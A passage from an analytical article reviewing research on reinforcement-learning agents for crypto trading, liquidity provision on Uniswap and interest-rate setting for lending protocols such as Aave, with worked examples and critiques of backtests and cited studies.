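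Now suppose that the average return is zero in calm markets and −2% an hour in a crash, with random variation of 1% around the average. The agent sells when its estimate drops below −0.1%, enough to cover the cost of the trade. Starting from an estimate of zero, the slow learner typically takes six hours to sell, after the price has fallen by about 11%. The fast learner typically sells after one hour. But in calm markets the fast learner would keep selling for no reason, because random variation alone puts its estimate below −0.1% about a third of the time, compared with 8% for the slow learner.

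No constant learning rate avoids both errors, and even an agent that learns quickly can adapt too late. On 10 October 2025, AAVE fell 14.3% (15.4% in log terms) within one hour, before an agent with hourly updates could have made one.

Learning is slower still if the agent keeps separate estimates for calm and crashing markets, as a Q-learning table does. If crash hours make up 2% of the total, 69 updates to a crash estimate take about 3,450 hours, or 144 days. In a neural network, the learning rate applies to parameters shared by many states, so these half-lives are only a rough guide. An update made in a calm hour can also change what the agent does in a crash.

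### What exploration costs in a live market

An agent that keeps exploring also loses money on random trades. Suppose it manages 20,000 USDC, makes one decision an hour and acts at random 5% of the time. If two thirds of those random actions are trades of 10,000 USDC, it makes 0.8 random trades a day. In a pool of 1,000 ETH and 2 million USDC with a 0.3% fee, each purchase or sale costs about 79 USDC in fees and price impact. The random trades cost about 1,900 USDC a month, almost a tenth of the portfolio, before gas. A badly timed trade can cost more. A random purchase of AAVE with half the portfolio, just before the hour in which it fell 14.3%, would have lost about 7% of the portfolio's value.

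A small trader can use the next market price to calculate what a different position would have earned, so it doesn't need to explore to find out. Exploration mainly helps the agent learn its trading costs and how the market responds to its orders. Both change in a crash. An agent that stops exploring saves money, but it may rely on estimates from calmer markets.

Exploration is free in a simulator, and designers use a lot of it. In *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026) used recorded order books from the exchange Binance to train agents to sell Bitcoin. In their main set-up, agents were still choosing 88% of their actions at random when training ended, which no owner could afford with real money.

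### Why backtests flatter trading agents

A backtest measures how a strategy would have performed on past data. If researchers try many versions of a strategy and report the best, part of that version's success is luck, a problem known as *backtest overfitting*. Suppose they test 180 unrelated strategies with no skill on one year of data. Each strategy's annual Sharpe ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so the best of the 180 will have a ratio of about 2.7 on average. In practice, the versions resemble one another, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

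*Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) cites a survey of 167 studies of reinforcement learning in trading that found such weaknesses widespread. (This is a different survey from the one by Hoque and colleagues, which also covers 167 studies.) In a stricter test, the paper's researchers developed a portfolio method on 24 stocks, froze it and then tried it on 82 others, where its main trading rule failed to carry over. Both groups of stocks covered the same years, so even this test did not include a new market regime. Some tests of liquidity and lending agents are weaker still, because they reuse market conditions or crises from training.

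An agent's behaviour also depends on the random numbers that start its training run. Ardaiz and colleagues trained each of their main set-ups 100 times on data from 9–14 January 2023 and tested the agents on data from 16–20 January. In 11 of the 100 runs of the standard set-up, the agent never chose to sell in any of 500 test episodes, so the simulator forced the sale at the end. A researcher who trained this agent five times would have a 56% chance of never seeing the failure. Aldridge and colleagues may have trained each configuration only once, which makes it hard to interpret the agents that held nothing in their experiment.

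Reducing the random actions faster during training removed the failure, but the failure returned in 19 of 30 runs when the researchers also changed the reward. None of their learned policies beat selling everything at once or selling in equal slices. The test favoured early sales because it ignored the effect of those sales on later prices and penalised late sales.

### Tests in falling markets

In *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026) ran the most informative recent crypto test. They used prices, trading volume and news from before 2023 to train four kinds of agent to decide each day whether to hold Bitcoin, stay out or bet on a fall. For each kind, they tried 180 configurations and chose the one with the best Sharpe ratio between January 2023 and August 2024, when Bitcoin almost quadrupled. They then tested the agents from August 2025 to April 2026, when Bitcoin lost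 a third of its value.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2023–24 | Sharpe ratio, 2025–26 | Return, 2025–26 | Largest drawdown, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 2.11 | −0.55 | −23.2% | 37.4% |
| DDPG | 1.87 | 0.23 | 1.6% | 35.3% |
| PPO | 1.58 | −0.85 | −33.8% | 59.2% |
| Policy gradient | 1.43 | −0.33 | −14.5% | 30.0% |
| Buy and hold | 1.95 | −0.87 | −34.3% | 49.7% |

All four agents did better than holding Bitcoin, and DDPG made a small profit. But the 2023–24 results were useless for choosing among the agents, because the rank correlation between their two sets of Sharpe ratios was exactly zero. Four agents are too few to support a general rule. PPO had grown its money more than 2,500-fold in training, then lost about as much as the market in the test.

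The training data contained crashes, including falls of 83% in 2018 and 64% in 2022. The weak point was selection, because Neagu and colleagues chose the final agents by their performance in a rising market. They suggest choosing agents by their performance across several periods that include both rising and falling markets, which they lacked the time to do.

The test also charged no trading costs, following the rules of the competition the agents were built for. At the 0.2% charged in training, eight changes of position would have erased DDPG's gain. The results come from one final training run per agent, so a repeat might produce a different winner.

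Maskiewicz and Sakowski (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Trade the Stock Market?*, tested two algorithms, each with two types of neural network, on data from 2019 to 2023. They included trading costs and retrained the agents from scratch every year. Holding Bitcoin turned $10,000 into about $107,000, with a maximum drawdown of 77%. The best agent, which used PPO, ended with $141,000 and a maximum drawdown of 55%. The other three ended with less than they would have by holding Bitcoin. The worst agent bet on a fall more than half the time while the price rose tenfold. It lost 85% from its peak and ended with $9,400.

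In Maskiewicz and Sakowski's tests on the S&P 500 index of US stocks, one agent made a large profit in the Covid crash, and another reduced its losses by staying out of the market on some days. These results don't support their conclusion, as a general rule, that an agent is likely to leave the market in conditions it has never met. A neural network produces an action for any input, familiar or not, and a profit-based reward doesn't make staying out the default. They also report no repeated training runs, so the large gap between agents could be partly due to chance.

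Training on varied conditions may help. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025), a market maker trained in a simulation with changing regimes earned 1.3% a year, compared with 0.8% for a benchmark. Such training prepares an agent only for the kinds of change the designer includes, although designers can use training against an adversary to search for harder ones.

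### Live trials

Live trials avoid hindsight bias, but few test learning agents. In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed public evidence through August 2026 and found few audited records of AI systems trading real money. They found no general AI method shown to earn lasting profits after costs across different market regimes.

The two large trials by Barton and colleagues, described earlier, used language models not trained on trading rewards. Neagu and colleagues did enter a learning agent in a live competition, but their paper gives no live result. They chose the deep Q-learning agent because it had the best results in 2023–24 and kept it even after DDPG did better in the later test, which was sound practice.

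Language models may also adapt less than their flexibility suggests. *EvolveTrade* (2026) tested a trading agent based on GPT-5-mini in a simulation using historical data from three months of 2025: one with flat prices, one with a sharp fall and recovery, and one with a steady rise. In all three, the agent relied on the same five measures, such as recent returns and volatility, on at least 90% of days. Its instructions on how to use its tools never changed.

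### A guarantee for any price path

Online learning may help with distribution shift. Its methods update after every step, and some have guarantees that hold for any sequence of prices, even one chosen to do the most harm. *Uniswap Liquidity Provision* (Bar-On and Mansour, 2023) presents such a method for concentrated liquidity. The method learns from rewards but is simpler than reinforcement learning because it doesn't consider how today's choice affects tomorrow's options.

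The provider divides its funds among price ranges of different widths, all centred on the current price. After each step, it calculates what each width would have earned and shifts funds towards the more successful ones. Each width's share is proportional to exp(η × its total past reward), where η sets the learning speed. This guarantees a total reward close to that of the best single width, even though the provider doesn't know in advance which width that will be.

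A profit is guaranteed only if there is enough trading. Let m be the average size of the log price change per step, γ the pool's fee and u the trading volume in a step divided by the pool's active reserves. (For concentrated liquidity, these are the reserves that an ordinary pool would need to offer the same depth.) The guarantee requires, at every step,

u ≥ 10 m² / γ

If price changes double in size, the required volume quadruples. The proof also assumes that u never exceeds 2/γ, that the price never more than doubles or falls by more than half in one step, and that moving liquidity costs no gas.

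In Uniswap's ETH/USDC pool in 2022, the price moved by an average of 0.55% an hour and the fee was 0.3%. The guarantee therefore required an hourly trading volume of about 10% of active reserves, but the actual average was 0.36%, about 28 times smaller. For the pool of USDT and USDC, two tokens that both track the dollar, the guarantee required an hourly volume of only 0.006% of active reserves, and the actual average was 35%.

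Enough volume guarantees a profit only in the long run. After T steps, the total log return is at least

¾ T m − 23 √(T ln N)

where N is the number of widths. With the 2022 figures for the USDT/USDC pool, this becomes positive after almost two billion years of hourly steps. A worst-case bound can be far more pessimistic than typical results, but this one offers no practical assurance to someone who provides liquidity for a year.

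In simulations on 2022 data, the method gained 67% in the USDT/USDC pool and lost 38% in the ETH/USDC pool. Raising the trading volume by 10% made the ETH/USDC result positive, so the volume condition is much stricter than necessary. But Bar-On and Mansour used a learning speed of 1,000, whereas their theorem calls for about 0.003, so the guarantee doesn't cover these simulations. They also ignored gas fees, and at 5 USDC per move, repositioning every hour would cost 43,800 USDC a year.

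Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would only keep the provider's results close to those of the best width on offer, and the options did not include withdrawing from the pool. In the ETH/USDC pool, every fixed width tested lost money, and the best lost 35%.

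## Agents that supply liquidity and withdraw it when volatility rises

Bar-On and Mansour's method adjusts only how widely it spreads its liquidity. A learning agent can also decide when to move its liquidity, where to put it and whether to supply any. In simulations, agents trained to avoid risk supply less liquidity near the current price in volatile markets, and they mostly stay out of the harshest markets. This protects the agent's owner but can leave a pool shallow just when many people want to sell.

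### What a position earns and loses

A provider of concentrated liquidity chooses a lower price a and an upper price b from a fixed grid, whose steps Uniswap calls ticks. The deposit buys a depth k, which measures how much trading the position absorbs for a given change in price. While the price p is between a and b, the position holds

USDC = k × (√p − √a)

ETH = k × (1/√p − 1/√b)

Suppose ETH costs 2,000 USDC and a provider puts tokens worth 10,000 USDC into the range from 1,800 to 2,200. The formulas give a depth of about 2,285 and a deposit of 5,244 USDC and 2.38 ETH. The same money spread over all possible prices, as in an ordinary constant-product pool, would give a depth of only 112. Providers share each trading fee in proportion to their depth at the current price, so the concentrated position earns about 20 times as much in fees while the price stays in its range.

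Concentration magnifies losses by the same factor. As ETH's price falls, traders swap ETH for the position's USDC. *Impermanent loss* is the shortfall compared with holding the original tokens. It is called impermanent because it disappears if the price returns to its starting point before the provider withdraws.

| ETH price | ETH in position | USDC in position | Value of position | Value if held | Impermanent loss |
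|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 0 | 10,232 | 10,232 | 10,476 | 243 |
| 2,000 | 2.38 | 5,244 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1,800 | 5.14 | 0 | 9,255 | 9,524 | 269 |
| 1,600 | 5.14 | 0 | 8,227 | 9,049 | 822 |

At 1,800, a provider who spread the same money over all prices would have an impermanent loss of only 13 USDC. Below 1,800, the concentrated position is entirely ETH. It earns no fees, buys no more ETH and loses value as fast as ETH does.

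Fees rarely cover the loss when the price keeps moving in one direction. With a 0.3% fee, a straight fall from 2,000 to 1,800 earns this position about 15 USDC in fees, against an impermanent loss of 269 USDC. The price would have to cross that distance about 18 times for fees to cover the loss. Providers therefore do best when the price swings back and forth inside their range, and they do badly in a crash.

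A provider can follow the price by closing the position and opening a new one, but each move costs gas and may require a trade. At 1,600, a new position with the same relative width would need about 52% of its value in USDC, so the provider in the example would first have to sell 2.7 ETH. That sale would lock in part of the loss and add to the selling.

Chionas and colleagues combine these effects in the quantity that their agents learn to maximise on average:

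profit = fees − impermanent loss − gas

Their risk-averse agents maximise a different quantity:

profit − φ × ∫ (ETH held − target)² dt

The extra term, an *inventory penalty*, is φ times the squared gap between the agent's ETH and a target amount, added up over time. If φ is 50 and an agent holds half an ETH too much throughout a simulation of length 1, the penalty is 50 × 0.5², or 12.5 USDC. The penalty depends on the agent's holdings, not on whether it loses money. But a position gains ETH as the price falls, so an agent that starts near its target incurs a growing penalty during a fall.

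### Agents that stay out

Chionas and colleagues trained PPO agents in a simulated pool where ETH starts at 1,000 USDC and each provider has 1,000 USDC. The outside price moves at random, with no trend and no sudden jumps, and most traders are arbitrageurs. An agent can move its liquidity at ten evenly spaced points.

The *flexible* agent chooses both ends of its range, up to 15 ticks from the current price. The *narrow* agent always uses a range of two ticks and learns only where to put it and when to move it. The researchers combined six levels of volatility, three gas costs and four degrees of risk aversion (including none) into 72 settings. In each setting, they trained each agent from ten random starts and tested it on 1,000 new price paths.

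The researchers compared the agents with four other strategies. Two deposit once and never move, one in a narrow range and the other in a wide one. The third uses a narrow range and moves it after a set number of trades, which the researchers tuned for each setting. The fourth follows a formula for the best range when moving is free, so they let it move at every decision point without paying gas.

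The table gives the mean profit followed by the 5% CVaR, both in USDC. In the low, medium and high settings, volatility is 1%, 2% and 3%, and gas is 2, 4 and 6 USDC. For the risk-averse agents, φ is 50.

| Strategy | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit once, narrow | 15.9 / −14.5 | 6.5 / −35.4 | 0.1 / −56.2 |
| Deposit once, wide | 12.8 / −15.1 | 4.1 / −36.5 | −2.1 / −57.3 |
| Move after a set number of trades | 49.7 / 6.9 | 5.7 / −36.2 | −5.4 / −62.6 |
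| Formula, without gas | 35.2 / 11.6 | 15.0 / −26.2 | −3.1 / −56.9 |
| Flexible agent, risk-neutral | 42.3 / 6.1 | 5.3 / −36.5 | −1.4 / −54.8 |
| Narrow agent, risk-neutral | 49.9 / 9.2 | 6.5 / −35.7 | −0.1 / −52.7 |
| Flexible agent, risk-averse | 30.4 / 3.1 | 1.5 / −9.1 | 0.0 / −0.7 |
| Narrow agent, risk-averse | 46.1 / 9.3 | 2.3 / −8.9 | 0.0 / −0.2 |

In the medium setting, risk aversion lowers the agents' mean profit by about 4 USDC and improves their CVaR by about 27 USDC. In the high setting, the risk-averse agents mostly supply no liquidity, so their mean profit and CVaR are both close to zero. This is sensible, since no strategy earns more than 0.1 USDC on average in that setting.

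The inventory penalty doesn't always make an agent safer. In the low-volatility setting, it reduced the flexible agent's mean profit by 12 USDC and worsened its CVaR from 6.1 to 3.1. This is probably because the penalty leads the agent to use wider ranges, which mainly reduce fee income in a calm market.

The formula earned more than twice as much as any learning agent in the medium setting, and it also beat the flexible risk-averse agent in the low setting. The formula paid no gas, which gave it a large advantage, because ten moves at 4 USDC each would have cost more than its whole profit in the medium setting. But the agents barely beat simple strategies that paid gas. In the medium setting, the best agent's mean profit was 6.51 USDC, compared with 6.48 USDC for depositing once in a narrow range.

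A provider can also reduce its risk by depositing less. In this model, profit before gas is proportional to the deposit, so putting a third of the money into the formula strategy in the medium setting would give a mean profit of 5.0 and a CVaR of −8.7. That is a higher profit than the risk-averse agents earned, with similar protection, though again before gas.

The agents that did supply liquidity also became more cautious as volatility, gas fees and risk aversion increased. The flexible agent generally chose wider ranges, and both types moved their ranges less often. Chionas and colleagues also found that when the outside price was below the pool's, one risk-averse agent moved its range down towards the outside price, which avoided buying ETH at the pool's outdated higher price. When the outside price was above the pool's, the agent left its range in place and let arbitrageurs buy its ETH.

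Each agent was trained and tested at a single level of volatility, so these experiments don't show an agent withdrawing as a calm market turns volatile. The agent couldn't observe volatility directly, and its option to supply nothing applied to its first decision. An agent could learn to withdraw if its inputs included volatility, or if its owner retrained it after a turbulent period. Even the high-volatility setting is mild, with a typical price change of 3% over the whole simulation, about a fifth of AAVE's fall in its worst hour.

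### Results on historical prices

In *Improving DeFi Accessibility through Efficient Liquidity Provisioning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Brini trained PPO agents on hourly data from a Uniswap pool of ETH and USDC. They trained on about ten months of data, tested on the next two, and repeated this for 11 test windows between 2022 and January 2024. Every hour, an agent could keep its range or open a new one around the current price. It couldn't withdraw, but it could leave its liquidity idle after the price moved out of range.

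The reward was fees minus gas and *loss-versus-rebalancing*. Loss-versus-rebalancing compares the position with a portfolio that always holds as much ETH as the position does but trades at outside market prices. It measures what the provider loses to arbitrageurs and excludes gains or losses from changes in ETH's price. An agent can therefore score well in a crash while its owner loses money.

The agent scored higher than a passive provider in 7 of the 11 windows. Its best result came in the window ending on 14 May 2022, which includes the collapse of TerraUSD, a token meant to stay at one dollar. It scored 17,893, compared with 1,555 for the passive provider. This suggests an agent that follows the price can keep earning fees in a turbulent market.

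The May 2022 window accounts for 77% of the agent's total lead. An appendix adds a twelfth window, ending on 1 April 2024, in which the agent scored −4,406 and the passive provider 1,457. Without the May 2022 window, the passive provider scores slightly more in total than the agent over the other eleven.

The passive provider was also easy to beat in volatile markets. It moved its range only every 500 hours, and the range extended just 50 ticks, or about 0.5%, on either side of the price. ETH's average hourly move in 2022 was slightly larger than that, so the price could leave the range almost at once. In the May 2022 window, the price was outside the range most of the time.

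The size of the scores is also doubtful. For those 11 windows, Xu and Brini report the same scores for deposits based on 2 ETH and 10 ETH, although fees and losses should grow with the deposit. They also trained 50 agents per window and kept the best, but they don't make clear whether the test results influenced that choice.

An earlier study shows how much a provider's results depend on the price of ETH. In *Adaptive Liquidity Provision in Uniswap V3 with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023) trained a variant of DQN on Uniswap data from 2021 to 2023. They first assumed that the provider hedged its ETH by betting in the futures market that the price would fall. With this hedge, the agent's profits were 9% to 69% higher than those of the strongest rival strategy. Without it, agents lost 11% to 29% of their starting funds in two of the four test periods and gained 2% to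 8% in the other two. The paper's text and results table differ on which periods brought losses. Recorded prices are consistent with the table, in which agents lost money when ETH fell.

Hedging gives a provider less reason to leave when the price falls, but it may shift selling to another market. The position gains ETH as the price drops, so the provider has to keep shorting more ETH to stay hedged. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent's actions don't affect anyone else, so their results can't show what happens when many providers hedge.

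### How caution makes a pool shallower

The position formula also shows how a loss of liquidity affects traders. If a pool's total active depth is K, a sale that takes D USDC out of the pool lowers the square root of the price by D/K, as long as K stays constant during the sale. If K halves, the same sale moves the square root of the price twice as far.

The earlier pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC has a depth of 4,472. The sale that took out 10,000 USDC lowered the square root of the price by 2.2, which left the price at 1,805. At half the depth, taking out the same amount lowers the square root by 4.5, which leaves the price at 1,620. A second sale that takes out another 10,000 USDC leaves the price at 1,620 at full depth but 1,280 at half depth. If a lending protocol took its price from this pool, the borrower in the earlier example, whose loan can be liquidated below 1,500, would be safe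 only at full depth.

Providers can roughly halve their depth at the current price by widening their ranges, without withdrawing anything. If the provider with 10,000 USDC widens its range from 1,800–2,200 to 1,600–2,400, its depth drops from 2,285 to 1,160. A provider that leaves its position unchanged stops supplying liquidity once the price leaves its range. Moving liquidity to lower prices, as the risk-averse agent did, reduces depth at the current price but adds it further down, where it may slow a later fall.

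This harm to the market is inferred from the pricing formula. In their profit calculations, Chionas and colleagues assume that the provider is too small to affect future trading, and each trade in their simulation moves the price by one tick regardless of the pool's depth.

The same researchers drop that assumption in a later simulator, *SAiFE-gym* (Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues, 2026), where each trade moves the price further in a shallower pool, and a shallower pool also attracts fewer trades. In their example, each tick range near the current price holds tokens worth about 50 USDC, so a trade of 250 USDC moves the price by about five ticks. If the agent, which has 1,000 USDC, added 100 USDC to each nearby tick range, it would triple the depth, and the same trade would move the price by only one or two ticks. If the agent then withdrew, the trade would again move the price by about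 five ticks.

Chionas and colleagues also used the simulator to train an agent across volatilities from 1% to 5% without showing it the current level. They evaluated the agent's reward rather than the stability of the pool's price, and left competition between several learning providers to future work.

When volatility rises, many providers may have reason to leave at the same time. *Optimal Fees for Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (2025) simulates a $60 million pool with a fixed fee and providers who hedge their ETH. When daily volatility rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, their combined expected profit drops from about $27,400 to $6,200 a day. Fee income falls only from $32,100 to $28,900, so most of the decline comes from losses on trades at outdated prices.

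If trading volume holds up while other providers leave, each one that stays gets a larger share of the fees. But each trade then moves the price further, which increases impermanent loss unless the price recovers. Staying is therefore more attractive in a brief panic than in a lasting fall.

### What providers do in live pools

Data from live pools doesn't clearly show that providers leave when volatility rises. *Optimal Fees for Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* compares the daily size of Uniswap's two main ETH/USDC pools with the volatility of ETH on Binance from January to June 2025 and finds no systematic withdrawals during volatility spikes. The same check on five other token pairs gave a similar result.

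This is evidence against a general withdrawal by liquidity providers, though the paper presents it only as a supplementary check. Daily totals can miss providers who leave for an hour and return. They also don't show where the liquidity is, so a pool can stay the same size while its providers widen their price ranges or the price moves away from those ranges.

*Exploring Price Accuracy on Uniswap V3 in Times of Distress* (2022) reports that when the price of a supposedly stable pair of tokens became volatile, providers had too little incentive to open new positions around the new price, because the pool's fixed fee didn't cover the added risk. The paper also concludes that providers as a whole weren't agile enough. A learning agent could react faster, but if its reward reflects the same low fees and high risk, it may just decide sooner not to provide liquidity.

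Providing liquidity is often unprofitable even in ordinary conditions. *Liquidity provision in CLMMs* (Urusov, Berezovskiy and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the results of providers in four ETH and USDC pools on the Base blockchain from September 2024 to July 2025. Only 15.7% made a profit, not counting any hedges or income outside the pool. Consistently successful providers often closed a position well before the price reached the edge of its range. In the most common type of winning position, the price had risen by only about 8% of the range's width. Taking profits early makes sense for the provider, but it means that liquidity from successful providers may not stay in the pool for long.

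Some providers add liquidity just before a large trade, collect a share of its fee and withdraw within seconds, a practice called just-in-time liquidity. Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Uniswap Labs and Columbia University, studied such positions in *Not All LPs Are Equal*, using data from February to November 2025. They counted liquidity as active if its owner withdrew it within 20 seconds, and valued each trade at the outside price 15 seconds later.

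In all 20 of the concentrated pools examined on Ethereum, the remaining, passive liquidity did worse than the pool as a whole. For example, in the Uniswap v3 pool of ETH and USDC with a 0.05% fee, the whole pool lost 1.15 basis points of trading volume and passive liquidity lost 1.51. For this pool alone, that difference is within the margin of error. On Arbitrum and Base, the gap was mostly close to zero.

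The data doesn't show which of these providers, if any, used learning agents. But an agent that learned to pick the better trades would leave more of the worse ones to passive providers, who keep a pool deep between large trades. Growing losses would give those passive providers more reason to withdraw.

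## Agents that set a lending protocol's interest rates and risk limits

Depositors in a lending protocol may also want to leave when markets fall, and a higher interest rate gives them a reason to stay. Researchers have proposed learning agents to set interest rates and borrowing limits. Aave already uses automated agents for part of this work, although their published descriptions don't mention reinforcement learning.

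### Utilisation, the kink and collateral limits

A lending pool's *utilisation* is the amount borrowed divided by the amount deposited. If depositors have supplied 1,000 ETH and borrowers have taken 920, utilisation is 92% and depositors can withdraw at most the remaining 80 ETH. At 100%, depositors cannot withdraw anything until somebody repays a loan or makes a new deposit.

Aave's borrowing rate rises with utilisation, gently up to a target called the *kink* and steeply above it. With U for utilisation and U* for the kink, the yearly rate up to the kink is

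base + slope1 × U / U*

and above it

base + slope1 + slope2 × (U − U*) / (1 − U*)

LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) gives the interest-rate settings for Aave's main ETH pool in early February 2026. Aave partly funds LlamaRisk to assess its risks. The borrowing rate started at 0% (the base) and rose by 2.35 percentage points (slope1) as utilisation, the share of deposits lent out, increased to 92% (the kink). It rose by another 8 points (slope2) as utilisation went from 92% to 100%. If borrowers had taken 920 ETH from deposits of 1,000 ETH, they would therefore pay 2.35%. If one depositor then withdrew 70 ETH, utilisation would jump to 98.9% and the rate to 9.3%, although nobody had borrowed more. The higher rate encourages borrowers to repay. It also attracts new deposits, because depositors receive the interest that borrowers pay, minus a share for the protocol.

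The protocol also sets a *collateral factor*, the share of a deposit's value that its owner may borrow, and the liquidation threshold used in the health factor. Changing the threshold affects existing loans at once. A borrower with collateral worth 20,000 USDC and a debt of 15,500 USDC has a health factor of 1.03 at a threshold of 80%. If the protocol lowers the threshold to 77%, the health factor drops to 0.99 and anyone can liquidate the loan, even though no price has moved.

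The rate follows the curve automatically, but people choose the shape of the curve and the collateral limits, usually through a forum discussion and a vote by holders of the protocol's token. In *Auto.gov*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe a January 2021 proposal to raise one of Aave's liquidation thresholds, which the community rejected after three weeks of discussion. They also found that Aave's risk settings often stayed the same while volatility and trading volume changed greatly.

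*From Rules to Rewards* likewise argues that votes were too slow when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. According to the paper, Aave's risk manager proposed new collateral settings on 22 November, and new rate curves for some tokens followed on 30 November. Such delays are the main argument for learned control, though they also give people time to catch a bad proposal.

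### Auto.gov: learning in a simulated protocol

Xu and colleagues trained a DQN agent to govern a simulated lending protocol modelled on Aave. The agent could raise, lower or keep the collateral factors of three tokens: WETH (a version of ETH for use in smart contracts), USDC and an invented, volatile token called TKN. The liquidation threshold always equalled the collateral factor. The reward was the change in the protocol's net position, defined as

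cash + loans owed to the protocol − deposits it owes − bad debt

A single pre-programmed user represented all depositors and borrowers. In some training runs, this user also attacked the protocol at random times. In each attack, the user inflated the price of TKN 200-fold, borrowed as much WETH and USDC as possible with TKN as collateral, and then defaulted.

Training took about 21 minutes on a laptop. The trained agent set lower collateral factors when attacks were possible, and TKN usually ended up with the lowest. In the examples shown, the protocol finished with a higher net position than a benchmark that kept every collateral factor at 80%. Early in training, the agent had done worse than this benchmark.

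These results are weak evidence that learned governance works. Xu and colleagues compare it with the benchmark on two well-trained episodes, one with attacks and one without, each picked from among the highest-scoring episodes. They don't report an average over fresh test episodes.

The benchmark was also a poor one. It used a collateral factor of 80%, while rival lenders in the same simulation used 70% for WETH, 65% for USDC and zero for TKN. At 80%, an attacker who inflates TKN's price 200-fold can borrow 160 times the token's true value, if the pools have the funds. Ignoring the cost of moving the price, the attack is profitable at any collateral factor above 0.5%. Setting TKN's factor to zero, as the rivals did, would have stopped the attack without any machine learning. The trained agent kept its factors moderately high when attacks were infrequent, apparently because the extra lending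 income outweighed the occasional loss.

Some of what the agent learned comes directly from how the simulated user was programmed. The user deposited more cautiously after every change to a collateral factor, so the agent learned to make few changes. When a loan became unsafe, money from outside the simulation repaid it and nobody sold the collateral. Falling prices could therefore cause bad debt, but not the forced sales that make prices fall further.

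### Learning from Aave's records

A simulator depends on its designer's guess about how borrowers and depositors behave. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead trains the agent on a fixed record of past states, actions and rewards. The agent takes no actions during training, so nobody's money is at risk.

The drawback is that the record contains only the results of actions somebody took. Suppose a pool's borrowing rate never went above 10%. A Q-learning agent may still estimate, wrongly, that 40% would work very well. An agent that could experiment would soon correct this estimate by trying the rate, but an offline agent can't. Training then compounds the error by favouring whichever action has the highest estimate.

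*From Rules to Rewards* tests three methods on daily data from Aave's pools of WETH and WBTC (a token that tracks Bitcoin), from March 2021 to February 2025. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that don't appear in the data. Behaviour cloning, which is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, ignores rewards and copies what was done in similar conditions. TD3-BC looks for actions with a high estimated value but penalises the policy for straying from the recorded ones.

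The agent observes measures such as liquidity, debt, utilisation and recent volatility, and changes the pool's borrowing rate B and deposit rate D. Its reward is

−a (U − U*)² − b B + c D − d [(ΔB)² + (ΔD)²]

where ΔB and ΔD are the changes in the two rates and a, b, c and d are weights. The first term penalises utilisation that is far from the target. With a target of 92%, the penalty at 98% is 36 times the penalty at 93%. The next two terms favour cheap loans and generous deposits, and the last discourages sudden changes.

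The reward doesn't include bad debt, although reducing it is one of the paper's stated aims. It also favours lowering the borrowing rate and raising the deposit rate together, and nothing in it ensures that borrowers' interest covers what depositors are owed. The paper reports that TD3-BC usually paid depositors more than Aave did, but it doesn't show where the money would have come from.

The researchers chose TD3-BC as the best method mainly because its training errors fell smoothly, while those of conservative Q-learning were unstable. Smooth training doesn't show that the resulting rates would have been better for anyone.

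### Would the learned rates have helped in a crisis?

The paper measures responsiveness by the standard deviation of rate changes. Over the whole period, TD3-BC's was 0.45% to 1.57% higher than Aave's, depending on the pool and the rate. The highest value appears for two different pools whose other figures are also identical, which looks like a copying error. In the windows labelled as stress periods, TD3-BC's standard deviation was up to 84.49% higher. The paper interprets this as a quicker response to turbulent markets.

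The absolute figures, here in percentage points, give a different impression.

| Pool and rate | Period | Aave | TD3-BC | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WETH on Aave V2, borrowing | Feb–Oct 2022 | 7.59 | 7.64 | 0.67% |
| WETH on Aave V2, borrowing | Jan–Dec 2024 | 0.118 | 0.157 | 32.69% |
| WBTC on Aave V3, deposit | Apr–Oct 2024 | 0.0054 | 0.0100 | 84.49% |

The 84% increase amounts to less than 0.005 percentage points, in a pool whose deposit rate hardly moved. The 2022 window, which includes the collapse of TerraUSD, is by far the most turbulent. In that window the learned policy's volatility was almost the same as Aave's, as one would expect from a method that penalises departures from the recorded data.

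*From Rules to Rewards* also reports that TD3-BC raised rates sooner or further than Aave did in each of three shocks: the collapse of FTX, the brief fall of USDC below one dollar in March 2023 and a crash in ETH in August 2024. But all three shocks were in the training data, so the comparison can't show how the policy would handle a new crisis.

The recorded utilisation came from people who faced Aave's actual rates, so it doesn't show how borrowers or depositors would have responded to the agent's rates. If the agent had raised the borrowing rate just before FTX failed, some borrowers might have repaid early, and others might have sold collateral to repay. The claim that the policy limits bad debt is based on the size of its rate changes, with no estimate of how many loans would have gone bad.

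The paper acknowledges that the policy also had no hard limits. Under Aave's own curve, the interest rate cannot exceed the base rate plus the two slopes. A learned policy without such a ceiling could set an extreme rate in conditions unlike those in its training data.

According to an appendix to the paper, *Auto.gov* cut bad debt by 50–60% and adjusted borrowing rates. But Xu and colleagues, who developed *Auto.gov*, report no such reduction, and their agent adjusted only collateral factors.

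### A live dispute over raising rates

*From Rules to Rewards* counts raising rates promptly in a crisis as a success. Aave's risk managers disagreed in February 2026 about whether that is the right response, after an automated agent had kept rates low through two shortages of ETH.

Chaos Labs, then Aave's main risk manager, ran the agent. Its proposal, *[ARFC] Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles*, was a response to the way a large withdrawal makes rates jump on a fixed curve. Under the published rule, slope2 starts low and grows while utilisation is above the kink:

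new slope2 = old slope2 × exp(k × (U − U*) / (1 − U*) × time)

Here k sets the speed of growth. The rule raises the cost of borrowing gradually, giving borrowers time to repay. People designed the formula, and the published accounts don't describe it as learned.

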